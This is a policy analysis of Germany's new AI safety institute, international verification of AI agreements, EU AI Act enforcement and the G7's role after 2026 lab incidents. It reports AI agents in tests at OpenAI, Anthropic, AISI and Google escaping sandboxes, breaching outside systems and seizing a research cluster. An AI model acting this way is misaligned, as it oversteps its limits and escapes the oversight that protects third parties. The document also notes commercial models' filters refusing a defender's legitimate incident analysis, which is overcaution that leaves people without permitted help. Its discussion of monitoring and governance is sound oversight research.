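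He then turned to Europe's dependence on foreign AI. He argued that Europeans have little insight into what foreign providers' models can do and could lose access to them at short notice. He said it was "five minutes to midnight" and that self-sufficiency was the only way to keep up with global competition. He wanted Europe to build AI systems that could compete at the technological frontier, and asked why more European companies were not investing in data centres. He acknowledged that energy costs more in Germany than in some other markets, but said the cost was not prohibitive: "Good money can still be made." He said companies needed to take more risks, because politicians could not deliver the data centres alone.

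The incident supports this argument only in part. A European developer at the frontier would have to run the same dangerous tests, and its agents could escape in the same way. The incident better supports Wildberger's point about access. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A capable model under one's own control therefore helps in an emergency, but Hugging Face managed with an existing one.

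### Which safeguards would have helped?

Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, which began with a connection that should have been off. It would also have kept AISI's agents away from the public, though it would have made the test less realistic. But OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents still got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Tests of the most capable models therefore need another safeguard in case isolation fails.

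Live monitoring is the obvious safeguard to consider, since none of the three organisations had it on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Incident reporting mattered more than might be expected. If the warning from late May had reached the right people at OpenAI, they might have acted before anyone outside the company was affected. OpenAI's public disclosure then led Anthropic to discover break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. But all of these disclosures were voluntary, and a company with more to hide might have published nothing.

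OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each chose their own outside reviewers. OpenAI brought in METR and the research group Redwood Research, while Anthropic and AISI both used METR. Wählisch wanted Germany's new institute to have an independent process for reviewing serious incidents, along with strict access controls, continuous monitoring and clear limits on what agents may do. He also thought the institute's security should face the same scrutiny it applies to companies.

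The ministry named only one of these safeguards, outside review, in the form of independent international oversight. Neither Wildberger in July nor the spokesperson in September mentioned isolation, monitoring or a duty to report incidents in the published accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all began to tighten their isolation and monitoring within weeks, without an international body requiring it.

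## What is Germany doing at home to assess powerful AI models?

AISI Deutschland started work in Berlin on 31 August without a photo call or fanfare, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). On 13 September, the ministry's spokesman presented it as the national part of Germany's answer. The institute advises the federal government on advanced models but cannot give orders to developers. For now, it consists of work by two existing agencies.

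### How Mythos made the question urgent

In May 2024, Germany, nine other countries and the EU signed a statement at a summit in Seoul supporting the creation of AI safety institutes and a network to connect them. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten months later, Fox and Leicht (2025) complained in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute") that nothing had happened since. Germany and Italy were the only signatories still outside the network.

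Fox and Leicht, writing for the think tank Kira, argued that a country without its own experts has to rely on the United States or Britain to pass on what they learn, and that either might withhold findings that affect its own national interests. They added that a foreign institute would want to know that someone in the German government could understand sensitive results and act on them. The second point is stronger because it holds even if Germany's allies are willing to share. They also thought the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, could not fill the gap because it has no mandate for national security.

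The question became urgent in 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Claude Mythos model could uncover vulnerabilities in operating systems and delayed its release. The German government had no access to the model at first, although the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was in contact with the company, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). The research centre CERTAIN noted in *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. Wählisch recalled a public debate in Germany about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system. German officials were poorly placed to judge this because they could not test the model themselves.

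The EU was not obviously better off. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* cited a Bloomberg report that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would receive access to Mythos, but ENISA would not comment despite repeated requests.

On 8 June the National Security Council decided to set up the institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which brings together ministers and the heads of security bodies. The institute was to pool the government's capacity to analyse modern AI models and to work with its counterparts abroad, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Wildberger said the next day that it should follow the British model, test new systems such as Mythos quickly and advise the government. The council's decision gives the institute backing well beyond the digital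 ministry, while the reports do not show such broad backing for the ministry's idea of an international authority.

### Two agencies and a virtual core

Two agencies divide the work of the institute, whose full name is the AI Safety and Security Institute. The BSI handles security, mainly what models can do in cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates Germany's energy, telecommunications and postal networks, handles wider safety risks, including people losing control of a powerful model. The interior and digital ministries share responsibility for the institute.

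The government calls this first phase a "virtual" core because the institute draws on capacity that the two agencies already have. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a digital ministry spokesperson confirmed in early August that the core was already working, some weeks before the official launch. In a second phase, the ministry wants to expand it in size and subject matter.

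The BSI was the obvious choice, since it had led the government's work on AI security until then. The BNetzA's main connection with AI is its new role under the AI Act. It coordinates the German authorities that supervise AI systems and supervises product sectors that previously had no supervisor, as it explained in July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). That work concerns products on the German market and requires different skills from finding out whether an unreleased model would deceive its testers.

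Besides testing models, the institute is supposed to study how AI affects security, assess the opportunities that advanced models bring, advise the government, and share relevant findings with businesses and civil society. The government calls it a "think and do tank", according to the city's business promotion agency in *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). At the launch, the digital ministry pointed to recent AI safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). The spokesman repeated part of this case for the institute two weeks later when he warned about systems that break out of test environments.

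Pralle and colleagues read the National Security Council's decision as mainly concerned with cybersecurity, a narrower focus than in the launch announcement. They also argue that the institute should be able to examine specialised models as well as general-purpose ones, because a model trained on genomes, for example, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. If the institute stretched the definition of frontier AI too far, though, a small staff would soon lose focus.

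### Site, legal form and money

Berlin is the institute's confirmed site only for the first phase. The government wanted the institute close to the ministries it advises, which makes sense because it may have to brief them at short notice and discuss classified material. Saarland and Bavaria had campaigned to host it, and individual members of the Bundestag had argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. Saarland's state premier offered to cover the rent for a time, and the state intends to try again for the second phase.

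The legal form was still undecided in the autumn. In July the government had told parliament that it could not yet give details. Pralle and colleagues, Kira, and the digital industry association Bitkom all favour a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government and modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation.

The argument for a company is mostly about pay. Bodies that depend on federal funding normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn, which makes it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide on exceptions itself where it has compelling reasons. The law also lets SPRIND carry over 30 percent of its annual federal funding to the next year and move that money between approved purposes. An AI institute could benefit from this flexibility because testing priorities can change within weeks,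 while federal budgets are annual.

Pralle and colleagues point out that these freedoms come from the special law and that a GmbH would not have them automatically. A GmbH would not make the institute independent either, because the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch is more concerned with this kind of political control. He cites the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and shifted its mission towards innovation and American competitiveness. He recommends stable funding, published research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The government could grant all of these under any legal form.

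The ministries did not announce a budget or a number of posts at the launch, and they did not answer Fame Systems' enquiry about them. The British institute has £66 million a year and more than 250 staff. In its position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, Bitkom asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It wanted the government to release the money in stages, as the institute recruited people with the right technical reputation. The condition is sensible because evaluators without the necessary skills could give false reassurance. But it is also hard to meet, because researchers of that standing are unlikely to join an institute whose budget, employer and long-term location are unknown.

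### How much should it cover?

Bitkom wants the institute only to do research and produce regular assessments for the government. It would limit this work to offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics would stay with the bodies that already deal with them. The day after the council's decision, Bitkom (2026) welcomed the institute as a step that brought Germany level with Britain, the United States and France.

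Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a wider remit. According to Wählisch, it would also take in ethical questions, data privacy and how far people supervise AI systems, as well as what employers, hospitals, the police and other public bodies do with AI. Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of the DFKI developed a detailed concept with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA cybersecurity centre in Saarbrücken. Baum described the proposed structure as "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, AI developers, industry, science and the authorities, and warned against simply building another centre.

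Like Bitkom, Kira wants the institute to have a narrow focus, but it emphasizes independence more. Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, describes an independent scientific institute that would detect and study AI-related threats to national security and advise the government on them. It would eventually have access to classified information. Fox and Leicht had also insisted on clearly separating the institute from the BNetzA.

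Bitkom's members include nearly all the major global digital technology companies, so it has an interest in keeping a new public body out of areas such as employment and data protection. Its argument about focus is still good. Testing whether a model can take over a computer network and judging whether hiring software treats applicants fairly require different experts, data and relations with companies. An institute without a confirmed budget is unlikely to do both well. The DFKI researchers have a point about the longer term, because the harms they list affect far more people today than loss of control does, and a government that hears only about catastrophic risks may neglect them.

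So far the government has come closest to Bitkom on subject matter, emphasizing cyber risks and loss of control, and it has promised to widen the remit later. It has departed most from Kira's design by putting the BNetzA inside the institute, whereas Kira wanted the two kept separate. Using existing agencies let Germany start within three months of the decision, and it also affects what developers will be willing to show the institute.

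### Why would American companies let it in?

Anyone can test a model once it is public, but by then attackers can use it too. To learn of a danger in time, an institute needs the developer to provide the model before release, usually with some of its safeguards off. AISI Deutschland has no power to demand this. Accounts of its launch mention partner institutes abroad but no AI company that has agreed to provide its models for testing.

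Bitkom thinks that excellent research would persuade companies to cooperate. The British institute's staff publish at leading AI conferences and in the journal *Science*, and Bitkom argues that developers share unreleased models with the institute because they benefit from its expertise. That is plausible, but Britain also benefited from starting early. It founded its institute in 2023 and recruited the first team from leading universities and companies within eleven weeks. A developer gains less from a second or third government tester than from the first, while each one adds work and another place where secrets could leak. Germany would probably have to offer something that Britain cannot, such as detailed knowledge of how a model might affect German industry and infrastructure.

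The BNetzA's double role makes this harder. Pralle and colleagues warn that if a company voluntarily shows the institute a weakness in an unreleased model, the BNetzA might use the information in its role as a supervisor under the AI Act and ask the European Commission to take action against the company. A company that foresees this will share less. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should pass the two agencies only general findings that do not concern a particular developer. This would be a reasonable rule for a separate institute, but it is hard to see how it could work while the agencies form the institute's core.

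Access to a model may depend on a country's relations with Washington as well as on the company. In June the US government decided to block access to Anthropic models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities, yet Britain's institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July. Asked about the US decision, Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that a country without a part in shaping such technology could quickly find itself "among the victims", according to DPA's *Minister* (2026). Fox and Leicht had warned in 2025 that Germany could not take its place for granted. They cited a proposal from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, for a coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

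### What happens when it finds a serious risk?

If AISI Deutschland found that a new model could disable hospital networks, it could brief the ministries and warn the hospitals. The BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security and could help protect German systems. But AISI Deutschland could not make the developer fix the model or delay its release, and the AI Act leaves enforcement against providers of such models to the Commission.

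Wählisch thinks the government should decide, before the first serious case arises, which authority can demand corrective action, when the BSI, the BNetzA or the EU's AI Office must become involved, and when the public should be told about the danger. Otherwise, he warns, the institute could produce "technically impressive research that leads to zero changes". Britain has not solved this problem. Its institute cannot require a company to strengthen safeguards, and a company can mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or how the company responded. An institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to the company's next model.

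This is in tension with the advice to keep the institute and the regulators apart. Developers will share more if they know nothing reaches a regulator, but then a dangerous finding may not reach anyone who can act on it. The best compromise is probably a short list, published in advance, of findings the institute must pass on, such as an immediate danger to life or to critical infrastructure. Everything else could stay confidential. Some developers might still refuse to share, but the others would know what they were agreeing to, and the government would not have to improvise in an emergency.

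Wählisch would also judge the institute by its effects. He suggests recording whether an evaluation led a company to change a model or helped an authority prevent an incident, and publishing aggregate figures where the details must stay secret. Counting reports would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether ministers and companies used them.

### From national institutes to an international system

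In October the government told parliament that the safety of powerful AI needed more research. It said it was expanding its ability to analyse and assess advanced models independently and working for common safety standards, according to the Bundestag's 27 October summary, *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). Fifteen months earlier the government had mostly referred parliament to the AI Act, but now it regarded assessing models as a task for Germany as well.

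René Hesse of the technology site mobiFlip reported the same day that the government was putting €250 million into safe AI. That figure covers safe AI in general, so it gives little indication of how much AISI Deutschland will receive. Hesse also reported that the government would not require suppliers to disclose AI-written code in the software it buys. The decision fits poorly with the aim of spotting AI risks early, since federal authorities will run that software.

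Germany can now contribute to common standards through its institute, which already holds technical exchanges with its counterparts in France and Britain and with the EU's AI Office. These partners are structured differently. Britain has a specialised body with its own budget inside a government department. France has combined four existing organisations without creating a new legal entity, which resembles Germany's virtual core. The AI Office evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the law on them.

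If the institutes agree on how to run a test and report its results, evaluators in Berlin can repeat a test done in London and check the finding. The institutes can also divide the work, with one specialising in biological risks, for example, and another in cyberattacks. Bitkom wants AISI Deutschland to build on existing British and American evaluations and to help write international technical standards. Reports of accidents, such as the British institute's in the summer, are also useful to all the institutes. A future international authority would need trained evaluators, who now work mostly for companies and a few national institutes.

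National institutes can still be useful where the EU has its own. Pralle and colleagues note that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market and by harm that can spread widely. A weakness that mainly threatened Germany's power grid might not meet that definition, even if it mattered a great deal to the German government. National security also remains the responsibility of each member state.

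But national institutes cannot provide the independent international oversight that Wildberger wanted. They can compare results only for models they can test, and access before release depends on the developer and perhaps on its government. Even if the institutes agreed on how to measure a danger, that would not oblige anyone to reduce it. The partners Germany named at the launch were all European, while the models that worry it most come from the United States. Bitkom's paper lists China among the countries that already have an institute of this kind, so there is at least a possible counterpart in Beijing.

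## Why would oversight need both the United States and China?

The ministry said that effective oversight would need both powers, but neither 凤凰网 nor Anadolu Ajansı reported any reason for this. The ministry may have thought it too obvious to explain. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, and the ministry might put it differently:

1. American companies make the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
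2. To oversee how developers build such models, inspectors need access to the developers' staff, chips and data centres. The state on whose territory these are can grant or refuse that access.
3. If only one of the two states accepts limits, the other gains by ignoring them.
4. Effective oversight of AI development therefore needs both the United States and China.

China has a small share of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on how to enforce international AI agreements, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about one in eighteen. Chinese companies probably have access to more, because they can also rent chips in data centres abroad. Even so, the case for including China rests more on the quality of its models and the chance that it will catch up than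 on its present computing power.

The second step applies to development more than to finished models. Outsiders can test an open-weight Chinese model after its release, but they can't learn that way how the developer trained it or what went wrong in the developer's own tests. Foreign inspectors would need Beijing's permission to find out. Washington has similar control over American models, as it showed in June when it decided to block access to some of Anthropic's.

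In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since acting alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Acting alone might also do little for safety. If a badly secured system anywhere could cause damage everywhere, a country that limited its own AI would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere.

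### An invented example

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing ahead with AI. The numbers in the table stand for how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If neither can see what the other is doing, A should race. Racing gives A 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

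Now suppose the two agree on restraint and let inspectors in. The inspectors catch secret racing with probability *p*, and when they do, the other state starts racing too, so that both end up with 2. A state that cheats can then expect

4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*.

A country that keeps the agreement gets a payoff of 3, while one that cheats can expect 4 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that inspectors catch it. Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. If inspectors catch 40 percent of cheats, cheating is worth 3.2 and the agreement will probably fail, but if they catch 60 percent, cheating is worth 2.8 and the agreement can last.

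The more a country could gain by racing alone, the higher the probability of detection must be. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch cheats more than nine times in ten. A government that expects a lead in AI to decide the balance of power will therefore demand much better verification than one that expects a modest commercial advantage. Inspectors would also have to catch cheats early. If a cheat had already built such a large lead that it still got 3 after being caught, even perfect detection would not make restraint the better choice.

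Good inspectors alone cannot bring about an agreement, however, because a state that expects the other to race still has reason to race. The two states would have to commit together, so the example is a reason to include both from the start.

The weakest assumption is that racing alone is the best outcome for the racer. In July, OpenAI's agents took full control of one of the company's research clusters, so whoever leads the race bears some of the danger. If that danger brought the value of racing alone below 3, each state would show restraint as long as the other did, even without inspectors. Governments do not yet seem to weigh the danger that heavily. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that both American and Chinese lawmakers appeared to be retreating from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind.

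### What can inspectors check?

Most proposals for verification start with chips. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips running for months, and very few companies can make them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only producer of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think authorities could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips, because secret data centres would be difficult to find.

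The chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but between hundreds of thousands and millions more have no known owner. It matched only 15 percent of the world total to specific buildings. Epoch worked mainly from public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones.

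Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at hidden sites. As developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability, they will be able to break the rules in smaller buildings, and there are many more of those to search. In the terms of the example, *p* is high for a huge data centre and falls as the site shrinks. They considered only technical feasibility, not whether states would tolerate the intrusion, so the practical prospects are worse than their analysis suggests.

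Inspectors could start visiting known data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, rates on-site inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with accounts of nuclear material, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples. Wildberger also had the supervision of nuclear technology in mind. The comparison works well for counting hardware but less well for finding out what it does, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next, and neither use leaves a chemical trace.

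*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous checks at declared sites, combining inspectors and tamper-proof cameras with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the checks could not confirm that the chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This safeguard is strong but very intrusive, so a state would have to value the agreement highly to accept it.

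Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its chips:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

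The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A state that punishes whistleblowers could keep a violation secret for longer. The technical methods could eventually give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers have made substantial progress.

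The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could learn things that counting chips would not reveal, such as how a company tests its models and whether it hides incidents. But they would need the company's cooperation. The strictest kind of audit, meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to earlier work cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Evaluators from an American nonprofit would also do little to reassure Beijing, which would want inspectors it trusted. American companies would worry about what information those inspectors might take home.

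AI research is harder to monitor than data centres because a team needs comparatively little hardware to find a more efficient way to train models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might verify limits on such work, and acknowledges that its findings could help those trying to evade them. According to the 2025 report on verification mechanisms, very capable AI systems might also defeat the checks.

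Chip counts also don't address the danger that the ministry singled out. Testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, and even a perfect register of the world's chips would not show whether a test environment was secure. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to achieve its purpose. Preventing the escapes that worried the ministry would take people inside the laboratories. The research is therefore more useful for enforcing a slowdown, which the ministry was unenthusiastic about, than for preventing escapes.

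### What Europe can do without them

The EU can oversee American and Chinese developers to some extent without asking either government, because those developers want European customers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

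The Commission can demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission can then order a provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's promises legally binding. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). Christoph put this at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

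The EU's enforcement of its AI Act is already a form of oversight, and it didn't need agreement from the United States or China. But it is thinly staffed. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its new powers where talks are not enough.

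The summer's incidents are the first real test of those powers. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission was already asking about the threat that the German ministry had called completely new.

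According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened, because it exempts some research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. Recital 25, a passage in the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret it, excludes models made and used solely for scientific research. Under the same recital, the Act should not apply to product-oriented research and testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service (text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). The companies can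 argue that a security test inside a laboratory is this kind of testing.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it says that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, responded that the Act is product legislation, centered on when a product enters the market, and that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

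Months before the incidents, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examined the closely related question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called it an open question. In his reading, the Act probably does not cover research and testing that come before any internal use, but it does cover a model that a company puts to work internally, unless the model's sole purpose is scientific research. He treats the duty to manage risks before release separately, as one that applies to models the Act already covers.

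On that basis, the Commission's case looks strongest for models that the company sold in Europe or was preparing to sell there, and weakest for OpenAI's unreleased research model, so the most serious escape of the summer could fall outside the law. The Commission may have an easier case on reporting. Soares wrote that OpenAI had failed to file a report required under the Act about a May incident in which its models got out of testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

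Acting alone, Europe could use access to its large market to put pressure on foreign companies, but mostly over their products. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing restrictions could say it had shut down one model and moved on to another. A recall would be even less effective for an open-weight model, because people who had downloaded it would still have their copies. The Commission also has no inspectors in American or Chinese data centres, and a company that stopped selling in Europe could keep developing AI at home.

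### Starting without China

Amodei's plan begins with American companies, and the recorded incidents support starting there. The agents that attacked real targets in the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all ran on American models. Google added another case four days after the German statement. Soares reports that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. American rules on isolation, monitoring and incident reporting could have applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without China's help.

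Rules of this kind would also put the United States at little disadvantage in a race. A company that seals its test environments properly loses some time and money, but it gains protection against its own agents. The third step of the argument for including China is therefore weak here, and the ministry's claim is too strong if it means no useful oversight can begin until both powers take part.

The claim that oversight needs both countries is much more convincing for limits on how fast companies improve their models. The United States is ahead, so it could accept such limits alone for a while, but each month would reduce its lead and strengthen the domestic argument for dropping them. Amodei wants to combine these limits with tighter controls on chips for China, which suggests that he does not expect American restraint to last without some way of holding China back.

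A group of willing states could do more than the United States alone. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea already belong to a network that, according to Christoph, is developing shared ways to evaluate models. If they agree on methods, one country's regulator can use another's results. States that host the chip industry could go further and track new chips together. The Netherlands would be essential because ASML is based there, which gives Europe a stronger position than its lack of leading AI companies would suggest.

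Such a group could restrict the supply of new chips to China, but it could not inspect the million or more that China already has. Beijing would also have little reason to see the arrangement as oversight if its main effect was to keep chips away from Chinese companies. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, the United States might be able to replace sweeping bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. China would then get something in return for opening its data centres. Only the two governments could make this deal with each other.

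## Could the G7 bring China in, and what other forums exist?

The ministry wanted China to take part in oversight, but it planned to pursue this through the G7, which China does not belong to. The plan makes most sense if Germany meant to seek agreement among its allies first and have one or more of them take the result to Beijing. That is a charitable reading of a short statement, and the ministry did not describe the plan this way.

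In July 2023, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2023) described Germany as relying on the EU and the G7 for AI regulation. Anna Christmann, then the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, said the government was not planning any national AI rules. Germany's government has changed since then, but the digital ministry still looks to the EU and the G7.

### How the G7 works and who runs it next

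Members use the G7 mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). It has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. Each calendar year, one member holds the presidency, hosts the summit, proposes the agenda and invites guests.

Any of the G7's seven members can block a joint statement. If they can't agree, the host can publish a summary in its own name, which commits nobody else. Canada did this in 2025, when Donald Trump left the summit halfway through. European officials feared a repeat in 2026, but the leaders agreed on nine joint statements at Evian, France, according to Euronews (2026).

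Countries outside the G7 can take part as guests. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea, Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates were on the guest list for the Evian summit, according to the Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026). In closing remarks published by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, French President Emmanuel Macron credited a "G7+" that included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt with coordinating the work from start to finish.

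China was not on the list, but it has been a guest before. Hu Jintao, then China's president, came to the 2003 summit in Evian, France, when Russia was still a member of the group. Germany used its 2007 presidency to start a regular dialogue with China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, called the Heiligendamm Process after the resort where the leaders met. It covered subjects such as investment and energy efficiency, and faded once the G20 had taken over much of that work. Germany therefore has its own precedent for involving China through the G7. Trump said in June 2025 that he would not mind China joining.

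But relations between China and the G7 have become more strained since 2007. One statement from the Evian summit covered the South and East China Seas and the Taiwan Strait, according to the G7 Research Group's count of the summit's commitments. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and disputes much of the surrounding sea with its neighbours. A Chinese leader who accepted an invitation would be visiting a group that regularly takes positions on these disputes, and would have no say in its statements.

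Timing is a more immediate problem. When the ministry spoke in September, the 2026 summit had been over for three months and the French presidency had less than four months left. By the usual rotation, the United States takes over in 2027, followed by Britain in 2028 and Germany in 2029. Leaders can act between summits, however. The G7 Research Group's *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit* includes a statement on the war in Ukraine that they issued in February. France's presidency also has a digital track, whose priorities the French economy and finance minister presented in February. Wildberger could have used that track without waiting for a summit.

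From January, however, the United States will propose the agenda and choose the guests. In Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global AI regulation and warned that it would hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump lehnt globale KI-Regulierung ab* (2026). The US is therefore unlikely to use its presidency to put an international oversight authority on the agenda, and Germany cannot put one into a joint statement over American objections. Germany could still raise the subject, or work on it with the other five members, but any result would not be a G7 decision.

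### What the G7 has already done on AI

The G7's main achievement on AI dates from Japan's presidency in 2023. The leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit that May, and in October they agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after they release a model, have it tested, publish what it can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the model against theft.

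The code had no reporting scheme until February 2025, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that does research and sets standards, launched one for the G7. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The scheme makes it easier to compare companies, but they describe their own conduct and no inspector checks the answers. Wildberger wanted supervision by an independent body, which would go much further.

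Japan also set up a friends group for the Hiroshima process in 2024, which now has more than fifty members that support principles the G7 had already written. This bears on the two-step reading of the German plan because it shows that a G7 text can win support well beyond the seven. But most of the countries that joined were already on good terms with the G7, and China is not among them. Xi Jinping had presented his own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, less than two weeks before the G7 published its code.

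Before the 2026 summit, the preview volume *G7 France* predicted that the leaders would focus on improving AI safety and establishing strong international governance. They did discuss regulation and security, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026), but much of the discussion was about who could use American models. Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended its newest models for every customer because of the US order against foreign access to them. In *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026), Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said the episode showed that other countries could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, thought it showed a need to "build out and diversify".

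In their joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. The assessments concern AI's economic effects and the scheme concerns which countries may use the models, so none of this amounts to oversight of the developers.

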